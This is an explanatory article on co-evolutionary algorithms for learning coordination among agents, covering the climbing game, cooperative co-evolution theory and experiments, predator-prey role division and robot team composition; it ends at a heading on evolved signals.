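# Co-evolutionary methods for learning coordination among agents

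## What is co-evolution, and why is coordination hard to learn?

Co-evolution is a family of computer search methods that improve candidate solutions by selection, where each candidate's score depends on other candidates that are changing at the same time. The name comes from biology, where species such as a parasite and its host adapt to each other. Researchers have used co-evolution to evolve game players, sorting procedures, neural networks and teams of simulated robots. It is attractive for training teams because nobody has to specify what each member should do, only measure how well the team did. The drawback is that each member's score then depends on its partners' merits as well as its own.

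### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Co-evolution is a variant of the evolutionary algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It then copies and varies the better candidates to make the next generation, and repeats the process. The chapter *The Basics* in *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a textbook on evolving neural networks, describes the standard steps.

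Suppose a robot must pass six junctions, turning left (L) or right (R) at each, and the correct turns are L L R R L R. A candidate is a string of six turns. Its fitness is the number of turns it gets right, each junction counting separately. The algorithm has no access to the route, only to the scores. It starts with four random strings:

| Candidate | Turns | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L L R L L L | 4 |
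| 2 | R L L R L L | 3 |
| 3 | R R L L L L | 1 |
| 4 | L R L R R L | 2 |

The first step is selection. The simplest rule, truncation selection, keeps the top-ranked candidates, here 1 and 2. It works quickly but reduces variety in the population, so many algorithms use less strict rules. Tournament selection, for example, draws a small group at random and keeps its best member.

Crossover then combines the two parents by cutting both strings after the third turn and swapping the tails. This gives L L R R L L, which scores 5, and R L L L L L, which scores 2. The first child scores higher because it got the good half of each parent.

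Mutation makes a small random change. If it flips the third turn of the weaker child, that child becomes R L R L L L and scores 3. The two children then replace candidates 3 and 4, which completes the generation. Average fitness has risen from 2.5 to 3.75, and the best score from 4 to 5. The algorithm needs only the scores, not the reasons for them, which is why people use evolution for problems where they can judge a result but can't calculate how to improve it.

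### When fitness depends on other candidates

If the route is no longer fixed, two robots carrying a long beam must choose the same direction at each junction, or the beam jams. A candidate's fitness is the number of junctions at which it and its partner turn the same way.

With a partner that turns L L R R L R, candidate 1 scores 4 and candidate 2 scores 3, as before. With a partner that turns R L L R R L, candidate 1 scores 2 and candidate 2 scores 5. The ranking has reversed although neither candidate has changed, so selection would copy candidate 1 in the first case and candidate 2 in the second. If the partners come from a population that is also evolving, the ranking can reverse from one generation to the next.

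Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, calls an algorithm co-evolutionary when an individual's fitness depends on its relationship to other individuals. He adds that such an algorithm could equally be said to evaluate interactions rather than individuals. Panait and Luke's survey, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describes this kind of fitness as "context-sensitive and subjective".

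On the fixed route, a score of 5 means the same thing in every generation, but in co-evolution a rising score may mean either that a candidate has improved or only that it now meets easier opponents or more compatible partners. According to the handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles*, this lack of an explicit yardstick makes it hard even to tell whether a co-evolutionary algorithm is making progress. People use co-evolution anyway, partly because some problems never had a yardstick. As Wiegand points out, a game-playing strategy has no intrinsic measure of quality and can only be judged by how it does against other strategies.

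### Competition and cooperation, in one population or several

In competitive co-evolution, a candidate gains at the expense of those it competes against, while in cooperative co-evolution, candidates that work together succeed or fail together. Either kind can run within a single population or between several. Yong and Miikkulainen (2010) note in *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* that one system can also combine competition and cooperation.

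The classic example of competitive co-evolution has two populations. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) wanted to evolve short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 items, human designers had reduced the number of steps from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis first ran ordinary evolution on a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each network on a random sample of lists to sort. The best result had 65 steps, for two reasons. The population settled on decent solutions that it couldn't improve without first getting worse, and after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the tests hardly separated good networks from mediocre ones.

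Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, and its fitness was the number of cases that the network facing it failed to sort. Once a flawed type of network became common, test cases that exposed the flaw scored well and multiplied, so the flawed type lost its advantage. The best network now had 61 steps, which was clearly better than the run without parasites and one more than the human record. Both runs had a head start, because Hillis fixed the 32 opening steps that most of the best known designs share. Evolutionary search later beat human designs for larger numbers of items in *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, but it did so by exploiting the symmetry of the problem, not by evolving the tests.

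Competition within one population naturally suits symmetrical games. The chapter *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, from the book by Risi and colleagues, describes Blondie24, a checkers program whose neural networks evolved by playing one another. It started without expert knowledge and reached expert level. Designers like competition because each improvement on one side raises the standard for the other, a spiral known as an arms race.

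On the cooperative side, the same chapter describes SANE, a system that builds neural networks out of single neurons. All the neurons belong to one population, and a second population, of blueprints, determines which neurons go together. Each neuron's fitness comes from the networks it took part in. A neuron that duplicates the others is of little use to a network, so the population tends to stay varied. The chapter's example of cooperation between several populations is an experiment by Yong and Miikkulainen, in which three simulated predators hunt a prey that runs as fast as they do, so none can catch it by chasing it alone. The predators evolved separately, but success was measured by how often the whole team caught the prey.

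### The climbing game

The predators face a coordination problem because they all want the same outcome but only get it if their separate choices fit together. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) defines the simplest version, the pure coordination game, in which two players each pick one of the same *n* actions and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The economist Thomas Schelling's example is a prize for two people who both say heads or both say tails. With five actions, only 5 of the 25 possible combinations match, so players who choose at random succeed one time in five. In the opposite game, both players are rewarded only when their choices differ, so coordinating does not always mean doing the same thing.

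In heads or tails, one match is as good as another. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, devised a game in which some matches are much better than others and near misses are expensive. They were studying agents that learn by trial and error, not by evolution, but the difficulty lies in the payoffs and is there for both. In this "climbing game", agents A and B each choose one of three actions independently. Both then receive the same number, the joint reward:

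| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | **11** (best) | −30 | 0 |
| **B plays b1** | −30 | **7** (lesser equilibrium) | 6 |
| **B plays b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The two marked cells are Nash equilibria, combinations of behaviours that no agent can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone. Let *u*(a, b) be the joint reward. A pair (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if *u*(a\*, b\*) ≥ *u*(a, b\*) for every action a open to A, and *u*(a\*, b\*) ≥ *u*(a\*, b) for every action b open to B. Since both agents receive the same reward, an equilibrium cell must hold the largest number in both its row and its column. The cells with 11 and 7 meet this condition. The cell with 6 does not, because A can move along the row to 7, and the cell with 5 does not, because B can move up the column to 6. There are no other equilibria in which each agent always takes the same action.

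Claus and Boutilier call an equilibrium optimal if no other has greater value, so the equilibrium worth 11 is optimal and the one worth 7 is not. When agents share a payoff, the best joint choice is always an equilibrium, but many equilibria are worse. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) gives an even simpler example, in which two agents must both go left or both go right. If each tosses a coin, they are in equilibrium because neither can do better against a partner that moves at random, but on average they earn half of what they could.

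Suppose A and B have settled on a1 and b1, which gives a reward of 7. To get 11, A has to switch to a0 and B to b0. If only one of them switches, the reward falls to −30, the worst score in the game. They can avoid this if A first moves to a2 (reward 6), then B moves to b0 (reward 0), and then A moves to a0 (reward 11). But the reward drops twice before it rises, and B's move leads to a higher reward only if A then moves to a0.

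The best joint choice yields 11 points, but it is also the least forgiving, because the payoff drops by 41 points if A slips to a1 or B slips to b1. A's third action, a2, never yields less than 0, whatever B does. This contrast can lead to relative overgeneralization, in which agents favour behaviours that do tolerably with many partners over those that do best with the right one. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the problem with this same game.

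Two agents that could read the table could easily coordinate on the payoff of 11, because it appears only once. Learning agents have to discover the payoffs by making choices, and each payoff depends on the partner's choice as well as their own. A second game by Claus and Boutilier, the penalty game, adds a problem that knowing the table wouldn't solve. Two joint choices pay 10 and a safe one pays 2, but if one agent aims for the first 10 while the other aims for the second, both receive a penalty *k*. The agents therefore also need a way to settle on one of two equally good options, such as a convention or a message.

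Both games have lasted. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses them with penalties as severe as −100, and *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game to test whether a learning method can escape a second-best solution. (Both list the actions in a different order, so the 11 sits in another corner.)

### Coordination and cooperation

A and B always receive the same payoff in the climbing game, so selfishness can't explain an outcome of 7 or −30. Cooperation under conflicting interests is a different problem, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In the version that *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses, two players who cooperate lose 1 each, and two who defect lose 2 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so the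 only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

The best joint result in the climbing game is hard to find, but once the agents reach it, neither has any reason to leave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best joint result is easy to see, but each player can do better by defecting. An agreement made beforehand would solve the problem in the climbing game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would also have to be enforced.

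*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same objective and "conflict" for failures among agents with different objectives. Agents have the same objective only if they prefer the same outcomes, so two agents that each want to win the same prize have opposed objectives. Many real cases fall in between. Teammates want their side to win, but each may also want to score the deciding point. Game theorists model this with the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players do better if their choices match, but one match gives them payoffs of 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3.

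In cooperative co-evolution, "cooperative" usually means that teammates share a reward, as A and B do in the climbing game, not that they have overcome a temptation to defect. Panait and Luke use the word more loosely, for any system whose designer *intends* the agents to cooperate, even if they fail to.

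## How does a cooperative co-evolutionary algorithm work, and when does splitting the search pay?

A cooperative co-evolutionary algorithm evolves each member of a team in its own population, as Yong and Miikkulainen did with their three predators. Candidates breed only within their own population and interact with candidates from other populations only in the joint task, where one candidate from each population forms a team.

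A "team" here can be anything with parts. Researchers have also used the method to find the best inputs to a mathematical function, with one population per input, or the best string of bits, with one population per stretch of the string. Much of what they know about the method comes from such problems, because they know the right answer in advance and can count how many trials it takes to find it.

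### One round, step by step

Wiegand calls one pass through all the populations a round. For each population in turn, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one or more collaborators from every other population to fill the remaining places in the team.
2. It runs the joint task once for each candidate and each set of collaborators, and records the joint reward.
3. It turns each candidate's reward, or several rewards, into a fitness.
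4. It breeds the next generation of that population from the fitter candidates, just as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would.

The collaborator is often the other population's "representative", the candidate that scored best in its last evaluation. There are no scores yet in the first round, so the program in *Cooperative Coevolution*, a tutorial for the DEAP software library, picks its first representatives at random.

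Suppose one robot loads crates onto a trolley and another unloads them. Population A holds three candidate controllers for the loader, and population B holds three for the unloader. The joint reward is the number of crates moved in ten minutes. The table gives the reward for every pair of controllers, but the algorithm has results only for the pairs it tries.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
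| **B1** | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| **B2** | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| **B3** | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The random draw makes A1 and B2 the first representatives, and together they move 5 crates. The algorithm first tries each loader with B2, which gives 5 crates for A1, 1 for A2 and 7 for A3. It replaces A2 with a slightly altered copy of A3 and makes A3 the new representative. Next it tries each unloader with A3, which gives 3 crates for B1, 7 for B2 and 2 for B3. It replaces B3 with a slightly altered copy of B2 and keeps B2 as the representative. After six trials, the representatives move 7 crates instead of 5.

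This is the serial version of the algorithm, which tests the unloaders with the loader that has just won. In the parallel version, both populations use the representatives from the previous round. The algorithm tests the loaders with B2 as before, and A3 wins. But it tests the unloaders with A1, and B1 wins with 6 crates. The new representatives, A3 and B1, move only 3 crates together, so the team has got worse even though each did better than its predecessor when tested.

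The parallel version isn't always inferior. Jansen and Wiegand (2003), in *Sequential versus parallel cooperative coevolutionary (1+1) EAs*, proved that the two versions are equivalent when the parts of the problem don't interact. For parts that do interact, they constructed a function on which the parallel version reaches far higher values, and a small change to that function reverses the result. The parallel version doesn't use the other populations' results from the current round, which helps when those results are misleading. Its populations can also run on separate computers.

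Both versions delete A2, although A2 and B1 would have moved 9 crates, more than any other pair. A2 had a single trial, with a partner that didn't suit it.

### Choosing collaborators

According to Wiegand, choosing collaborators may be the most important decision in designing such an algorithm. The designer must decide how many to use, how strongly to favour good ones, and how to combine the rewards if there are several.

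When each is paired with B1 and then B2, A1 earns rewards of 6 and 5, A2 earns 9 and 1, and A3 earns 3 and 7. If fitness is the highest reward, A2 ranks first with 9. If it is the average, A1 ranks first with 5.5 and the others have 5. If it is the lowest reward, A1 ranks first and A2 last. Whether A2 survives selection can therefore depend on how fitness is calculated from the same six trials.

Each extra collaborator requires more trials. With four populations of ten candidates each, testing one candidate in every possible team takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 trials, so most designs use only one or two collaborators. Using the best candidate as the collaborator shows how well the others fit into the strongest team so far, but it also makes the whole population adapt to that one partner. A random collaborator may suit a candidate better, but it may also be useless.

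Designers can also mix the two, as Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong did in the 1994 paper that introduced the method. They were minimizing mathematical functions and gave each variable its own population. They compared this with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves complete sets of variables in a single population. Their first version scored each candidate with the current best from every other population. They tested it on the Rastrigin, Schwefel, Griewank and Ackley functions, four standard tests with many shallow dips in which a search can get stuck. On all four, this version found lower values than the genetic algorithm and found them sooner.

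On a fifth function, Rosenbrock's, the first version did worse than the genetic algorithm. In two variables, the function is

*f*(x₁, x₂) = 100(x₁² − x₂)² + (1 − x₁)²

and its lowest value is 0, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The first term ties the variables together, because it heavily penalises any x₂ that differs from the square of x₁. If x₂ is 0, the best x₁ is about 0.16. With x₁ at 0.16, the best x₂ is about 0.026, and the best x₁ then moves only to 0.21. Each population adapts to the other's current best, so they creep towards 1 in tiny steps.

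Potter and De Jong's second version scored each candidate twice, once with the best partners and once with random ones, and kept the better result. This helped on Rosenbrock's function. An x₁ of 0.8 is much closer to the solution than 0.16, but with x₂ = 0 it gives a value of 41, which makes it look like a bad candidate. If it is randomly paired with an x₂ of 0.64, the value is 0.04. This version needs twice as many trials per candidate, which is wasteful when the variables don't interact. Wiegand describes the 1994 results as minimal evidence that interactions between populations may require a more elaborate choice of collaborators.

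The gain over a genetic algorithm also depends on which genetic algorithm is used for comparison. *On Cooperative Coevolution and Global Crossover* (2023) again tested Rastrigin's and Rosenbrock's functions, along with several others. For problems with more than 100 variables, the best solutions came from a single population that used "global" crossover, which isn't limited to two parents per child. Some of the benefit of separate populations may therefore come from combining parts from many sources, which a single population can also do.

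### Species that find their own roles

In the 1994 experiments, the designers assigned each population a variable. Potter and De Jong, in *Cooperative Coevolution* (2000), investigated whether populations, which they call species, can work out a division of labour themselves. In their string-matching task, each species supplies one string, and these few strings have to resemble a much larger set of target strings as closely as possible.

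Komosinski explains the scoring in *Cooperative and competitive coevolution*, a university lecture that covers the study. The match between two strings is the number of positions at which they agree. Each target counts only its best match among the team's strings, and the joint reward is the average over all targets. The targets contained hidden patterns. In the simplest set, each target was 64 bits long, with all 1s in either the first or the second half and random bits in the other.

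A smaller case shows why the species specialise. Suppose the targets are 1111 and 0000, and one species already supplies 1111. If a second species also supplies 1111, the average match is 2, because neither string matches any bit of 0000. If it supplies 1100, the average rises to 3, and if it supplies 0000, to 4. Selection in the second species therefore favours strings that match the target the first species misses, although nobody has assigned it that role.

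Potter and De Jong found that the species spread out over the different patterns and adjusted when the number of species or the roles of the others changed. The algorithm could also set the number of species itself. It added a new, random species when the best team stopped improving, and removed a species if the team scored almost as well without it. In the run that Komosinski shows, it added species in generations 22, 63 and 138. From generation 176, it repeatedly added species and then removed them because they contributed too little.

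The task is forgiving because only the best match for each target counts, so a useless string never lowers the team's score. By contrast, a bad unloader can ruin a good loader's work, and then we can't tell from the low score which of them should change. Potter and De Jong later used the same architecture to evolve neural networks, whose parts depend more heavily on each other.

### When separate populations are faster

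One argument for separate populations is that they make the search smaller. Suppose *f*(x, y) = *g*(x) + *h*(y), and x and y can each take three values. There are nine combinations, but optimising x and y separately requires testing only six values. A function that breaks up into a sum like this is called separable. By this argument, splitting should help most when a function is as separable as possible.

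Jansen and Wiegand (2003), in *Exploring the Explorative Advantage of the Cooperative Coevolutionary (1+1) EA*, proved that this expectation is wrong. They analysed the simplest possible algorithms so that they could calculate the average number of trials each needs to find the best string of *n* bits. The ordinary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, copies its single candidate, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy is at least as good. The cooperative version cuts the string into *k* pieces of length *l* = *n*/*k* and assigns each to a population of one candidate. The populations take turns, and each flips its bits with probability 1/*l*.

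In a linear function, every bit contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. No function is more separable, yet splitting the search gains nothing. The ordinary algorithm needs on the order of *n* log *n* trials, and Jansen and Wiegand proved that the cooperative version needs at least that many, up to a constant factor, however many populations there are. They conjectured that it doesn't need more, and *Is CC-(1+1) EA more efficient than (1+1) EA* later proved this.

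Suppose a 64-bit string is searched either whole or as four populations with 16 bits each. In the whole string, a given bit flips with probability 1/64 in each trial. In the split version it flips with probability 1/16, but its population gets only every fourth trial, so on average it also flips once in 64 trials. A linear function needs only single flips, so the useful mutations are equally frequent in both versions.

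If two particular bits have to flip together, this happens once in 64 × 64 = 4,096 trials in the single string, but once in 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 trials in the split version if both bits belong to the same population. For three bits in the same population, the split version is 16 times as fast. In general, a simultaneous flip of *b* bits within one population is about *k*^(*b*−1) times as frequent with *k* populations as in the single string.

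The cooperative version has an advantage because it mutates one part more vigorously while keeping the other populations' bits fixed during the trial. Raising the ordinary algorithm's mutation rate to 1/16 would not have the same effect. While 16 of the bits were being improved, the other 48 would all stay unchanged in only about 5% of trials, and in the rest, a mutation might break something that already worked.

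To prove that this can matter, Jansen and Wiegand devised a function that requires several bits to flip at once. They divided the string into *k* pieces, and each piece into blocks of *b* bits. In each piece, the function LOB counts how many blocks in a row, starting from the left, consist entirely of 1s. The whole function, CLOB, is

CLOB(x) = *n* × (sum of LOB over all pieces) − (number of 1s in x)

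With *b* = 2, a piece might read 11 00 00. Changing it to 11 11 00 gains *n* − 2 points, but changing it to 11 10 00 loses one point. Because of the subtraction, the search also turns the 1s in unfinished blocks back into 0s, so nearly every new block requires *b* simultaneous flips.

If each piece has its own population, the average numbers of trials are of the following order:

| Algorithm | Trials needed on CLOB |
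|---|---|
| Ordinary (1+1) EA | *n*^*b* × (*n*/(*bk*) + ln *k*) |
| Cooperative (1+1) EA | *k* × *l*^*b* × (*l*/*b* + ln *k*) |

Since *l* = *n*/*k*, the two brackets are equal, and dividing the first line by the second gives *k*^(*b*−1). With four populations, this ratio is 4 for two-bit blocks and 256 for five-bit blocks. If *k* and *b* grow with *n* in a suitable way, the ordinary algorithm's time grows faster than any power of *n*, while the cooperative algorithm's does not.

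Wiegand tested the prediction on CLOB with four pieces and blocks of two bits, using strings of 8 to 64 bits. The cooperative algorithm needed significantly fewer trials, and the gap widened as the strings got longer. The same was true of a more realistic version with ten candidates per population. But theory does not yet fully explain the versions that people use on large problems, and *Cooperative Coevolution for Non-Separable Large-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2023) calls for a deeper analysis of them.

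### When the parts depend on each other

Splitting doesn't always help on a separable problem, and it can be harmless on an inseparable one. The function LEADINGONES counts the 1s before the first 0, so 11011111 scores 2. None of the later 1s count until the third bit is right, which makes the function completely inseparable. Yet Wiegand proved that the simple cooperative algorithm needs on the order of *n*² trials, the same as the ordinary one. Both have to solve the string from left to right, and changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the score, whatever the other populations contain. *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (2022) notes in a summary of this work that the cooperative version is faster on some inseparable problems.

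Wiegand also joined two LEADINGONES strings into one of 128 bits and divided it among different numbers of populations. Going from two populations to sixteen raised the average number of trials from 8,842 to 11,930, a modest increase considering how many interactions now crossed population boundaries. When he fixed the mutation rate at 1/64, the same change raised the average from 8,428 to 40,193. With sixteen populations, each has only 8 bits, and at that rate 88% of copies are identical to their parent. This again suggests that much of the benefit of giving each population a small part comes from being able to use a higher mutation rate.

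A single collaborator was always best in these tests. With two populations, using two collaborators instead of one doubled the number of trials to about 17,500, and using three tripled it. The results were different on CLOB when Wiegand split the blocks between populations. He used 128 bits, two pieces, blocks of two bits and two populations. In one arrangement, each population had a whole piece. In the other, neighbouring bits went to different populations, so every block was shared. The table shows the average value reached after 100,000 trials, where higher is better.

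| Collaborators | Whole pieces, best partners | Whole pieces, random partners | Shared blocks, best partners | Shared blocks, random partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,811 | 1,708 | 379 | 783 |
| 2 | 1,140 | 1,168 | 477 | 789 |
| 3 | 1,003 | 1,023 | 499 | 811 |

Additional collaborators only waste trials with whole pieces, but they help with shared blocks, where random partners work better than the best ones. Still, no choice of collaborators comes close to making up for the bad division, and no run with shared blocks found the optimum.

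Suppose both populations have a 0 in a shared block. If only one switches to 1, the team loses a point. If both switch, and the block is next in line, the team gains 126. As in the climbing game, neither population can move toward the gain alone without first lowering the score. LEADINGONES has just as many interactions across populations, but none of them lowers the score for a change in the right direction. Wiegand concludes that the kind of interaction matters, not the amount. He also proved that the simple cooperative algorithm nearly always fails on TRAP, a function in which almost every small step leads away from the optimum, no matter how long the algorithm runs.

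His experiments on how to pick and score partners gave less clear-cut results. In a second series with shared blocks, this time with 64 bits, the number of partners and the way the algorithm combined the rewards both mattered, but how strongly it favoured good partners made no difference. With four partners, taking the highest reward led to an average value of 596, compared with 507 for the mean and 398 for the lowest.

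In function optimisation, you can often avoid the problem by testing which variables interact and putting those in the same population. For a team of agents, the division usually follows from the task, because each robot has its own controller. The loader and the unloader have to work well together, so the most important interactions are between their populations.

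## How do evolved teammates come to divide roles?

Designers don't have to assign roles in advance, even when each robot has its own controller. Yong and Miikkulainen evolved three predators that began with random controllers and ended up with distinct roles.

Three predators hunt one prey on a grid of 100 by 100 cells that wraps around, so a predator that leaves at the top comes back in at the bottom. The predators start side by side in the bottom left corner, and the prey starts at a random place. In each step, all four move at the same time, one cell north, south, east or west. The prey always runs directly away from the nearest predator. A predator catches it by moving onto its cell, and the team has 150 steps to do so. Since the prey is as fast as the predators and the grid has no walls to trap it against, they can't catch it by chasing it in a pack and have to approach from different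 directions.

### One controller or three

Yong and Miikkulainen compared three ways of controlling a team of three predators. In the first, a single neural network moves all three. In the second, each predator has its own network and broadcasts its position to the others. In the third, each predator has its own network and receives only the prey's position.

Their method applies co-evolution at two levels. Every neuron in a network's middle layer has its own population of 100 candidates. In each trial, the program draws one neuron at random from every population, builds the networks and lets the team hunt nine times. Each neuron used then receives the team's average score. The score for a hunt depends on how close all three predators are to the prey at the end if they catch it, and on how much of the distance they have closed if they don't. Each generation has 1,000 trials, so each neuron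 takes part in about ten, with different partners.

Starting with the full task didn't work, because untrained predators rarely got close enough to the prey to learn how to catch it. Yong and Miikkulainen therefore trained them in six stages. The prey stood still in the first stage. In each later stage it moved faster and fled from the nearest predator more often, until it was as fast as the predators and always fled. A team had solved the task when it could catch the prey from nine standard starting positions. The table compares the designs over ten runs each.

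| Design | What each network receives | Weights per network | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central controller | Prey's position relative to each predator | 189 | About 50% more than the communicating predators |
| Separate predators, communicating | Positions of the prey and both teammates | 88 | Over twice as many as the non-communicating predators |
| Separate predators, not communicating | Position of the prey | 21 | Fewest |

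The central controller and the communicating predators took about the same time on the easier stages and differed only on the hardest. The predators that couldn't see each other were faster than both at every stage.

### Chasers, blockers and stigmergy

In a typical hunt by a non-communicating team, two predators first move east and the third moves west. The prey flees, and eventually each predator finds it directly to the north. The two that went east chase it north, while the third, the blocker, moves only sideways to stay in line with it. Because the grid wraps around, the prey runs north and approaches the blocker from the south, with the chasers close behind.

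None of the three predators knows where the others are, but each one's movements affect what the prey does, and all three respond to the prey's position. Biologists call this kind of indirect coordination stigmergy. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build a nest, where one termite's changes to the nest prompt others to continue the work.

The roles emerge much as they do in Potter and De Jong's string-matching species. If many candidates for the first predator happen to go west, selection in the second population favours candidates that go east and help to trap the prey. Having partners that go east then makes going west more useful in the first population, so the two tendencies strengthen each other.

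Predators that knew their teammates' positions took longer to evolve, even though they could have ignored this information. But 91% of their actions depended on it. Their teams also switched between and mixed two or more strategies, so each predator had to cope with many more situations. Yong and Miikkulainen compare these teams to a pickup football side whose players must keep watching each other, and the non-communicating predators to a well-trained team.

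Their next experiment suggests that the initial weights matter more than the information itself. They gave the predators their teammates' positions but started the weights on those inputs at zero, so the positions had no effect at first. Only 14% of the evolved actions then depended on teammates. The predators needed about a third as many generations as before, no more than those that couldn't see each other. With random initial weights, evolving some use for the information was apparently easier than evolving to ignore it.

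### How far does the result generalise?

The non-communicating networks are much smaller than the others, which might have explained why they evolved quickly. To check this, Yong and Miikkulainen gave all three designs the large architecture of the central controller and fed random noise into any inputs a design didn't need. Each design still took about the same number of generations. They also repeated the experiment with the predators starting at random positions, and a team now passed if it caught the prey in 750 of 900 tests. The random starts made the task harder for every design, but the order of the three designs stayed the same.

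Other tests changed the prey's behaviour after evolution had finished. When the prey moved three times as fast and made 20% or 50% of its moves at random, the non-communicating teams still caught it about half the time and did better than the communicating ones. Neither kind of team did well against a prey that always ran to the right, because the predators' coordination relies on the prey's reactions and this prey didn't react to them.

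All this evidence comes from one small task in which fixed roles work very well. Yong and Miikkulainen point out that in another common version of the task, the predators must occupy particular cells around the prey at the same moment, which is very hard without knowing where the others are. Communication may also be necessary if obstacles can stop a predator from doing its part. Yong and Miikkulainen expect fixed roles to work for a bank of lifts that each serve certain floors, or for robots that clean a surface together, but they didn't test this. The predators also communicated only by broadcasting their positions. A predator that could announce "I'll block" might have been more useful to its teammates. The experiment therefore shows that extra information can slow evolution down when fixed roles are enough, but it is only weak evidence about the value of communication in general.

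Yong and Miikkulainen ran two more tests to see whether the predators had to evolve together and whether they had to differ. First, they evolved three predators separately, each alone with the prey, and then put them on one grid. All three chased the prey in the same direction and never caught it. The researchers also tested teams of three copies of one network, this time with each copy receiving its teammates' positions. These teams solved the task in only 3 of 100 runs. The copies start next to each other, receive similar inputs and make the same first moves, so they have trouble separating.

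### Should teammates be copies?

A homogeneous team consists of copies of one controller, while the members of a heterogeneous team have different ones. Evolution has to find only one controller for a homogeneous team, an advantage that this task hides. Besides choosing between these two types of team, a designer must choose whether to select the best individuals, regardless of their team, or the best teams. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested all four combinations of these choices in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*.

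They simulated teams of ten small robots that carry tokens to one side of an arena 50 cm square. One robot can move a small token, but a large one takes at least two. There were three tasks:

- **Small tokens only.** Each of the six tokens gives 1 point to the robot that delivers it.
- **Large tokens only.** Each of the four tokens gives 1 point to all ten robots, including those that didn't help.
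- **Both kinds.** The arena contains six small and four large tokens, with the same points as before.

Every combination had a population of 100 teams that evolved for 300 generations, with 20 runs per task. The table compares the scores of the resulting teams.

| Team and selection | Small tokens | Large tokens | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous, best individuals | Middle | Highest | Highest |
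| Homogeneous, best teams | Middle | Highest | Highest |
| Heterogeneous, best individuals | Highest | Lower | Lower, favouring small tokens |
| Heterogeneous, best teams | Lowest | Lower | Lower, favouring large tokens |

For homogeneous teams, it made no difference whether selection picked individuals or teams, because all ten robots in a team have the same genes.

When the robots didn't need each other, heterogeneous teams did best if selection picked individuals. A heterogeneous team tests ten controllers at once and a homogeneous team only one, so evolution could search more widely with heterogeneous teams. This advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of controllers and tests per controller. Heterogeneous teams still did worst under team selection, because it discarded good robots in bad teams and kept bad robots in good ones.

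With large tokens, homogeneous teams scored up to 70% higher than heterogeneous ones, partly because every robot received the points, so selection couldn't favour the robots that helped. Waibel and colleagues therefore equalised the number of controllers again and gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a token, instead of 1 point to all ten. Individual selection now worked better than team selection in heterogeneous teams, but homogeneous teams still scored higher, probably because a robot in a heterogeneous team has to work with nine different partners, and with nine new ones in the next generation.

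### Relatedness and the level of selection

The third task adds a conflict of interest. A large token is worth 10 points to the team and a small one is worth 1. But a robot that delivers a small token moves one point ahead of its teammates, while a robot that helps with a large one only stays level with them. When teammates differed and were selected individually, the robots mostly collected small tokens.

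Waibel and colleagues also changed how points were shared in the middle of a run. For the first 300 generations, only the robots that moved a large token got points for it, and the teams collected a higher proportion of large tokens than of small ones. Then all ten robots shared those points. By generation 500, the teams were collecting a higher proportion of small tokens, and their scores had dropped. The average robot was worse off even though selection had favoured the highest-scoring robots throughout, because a robot only has to outscore its competitors to reproduce.

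Biologists know this problem from the evolution of altruism. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, says that a costly act of helping can spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to those it helps, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more similar two individuals are genetically than two random members of the population. It is 1 for the copies in a homogeneous team, so helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. In Waibel's heterogeneous teams it is 0, and then no benefit is large enough. Team selection offers a second way out, because a robot gains nothing by outscoring teammates if the whole team is selected or rejected together. This explains why heterogeneous teams under team selection still favoured the large tokens, even though they evolved inefficiently.

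The predators also had different controllers and shared a team score, yet they evolved well, probably for two reasons. Each candidate neuron was tested in about ten teams per generation, whereas each robot's controller was tested in only one. Each predator also had its own populations, so candidate neurons for the blocker were always teamed with candidates for the two chasers. Waibel's robots all came from one population that the program reshuffled into new teams every generation. None of Waibel's tasks rewarded specialisation, so they couldn't show the main benefit of different controllers.

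### When robots evolve signals

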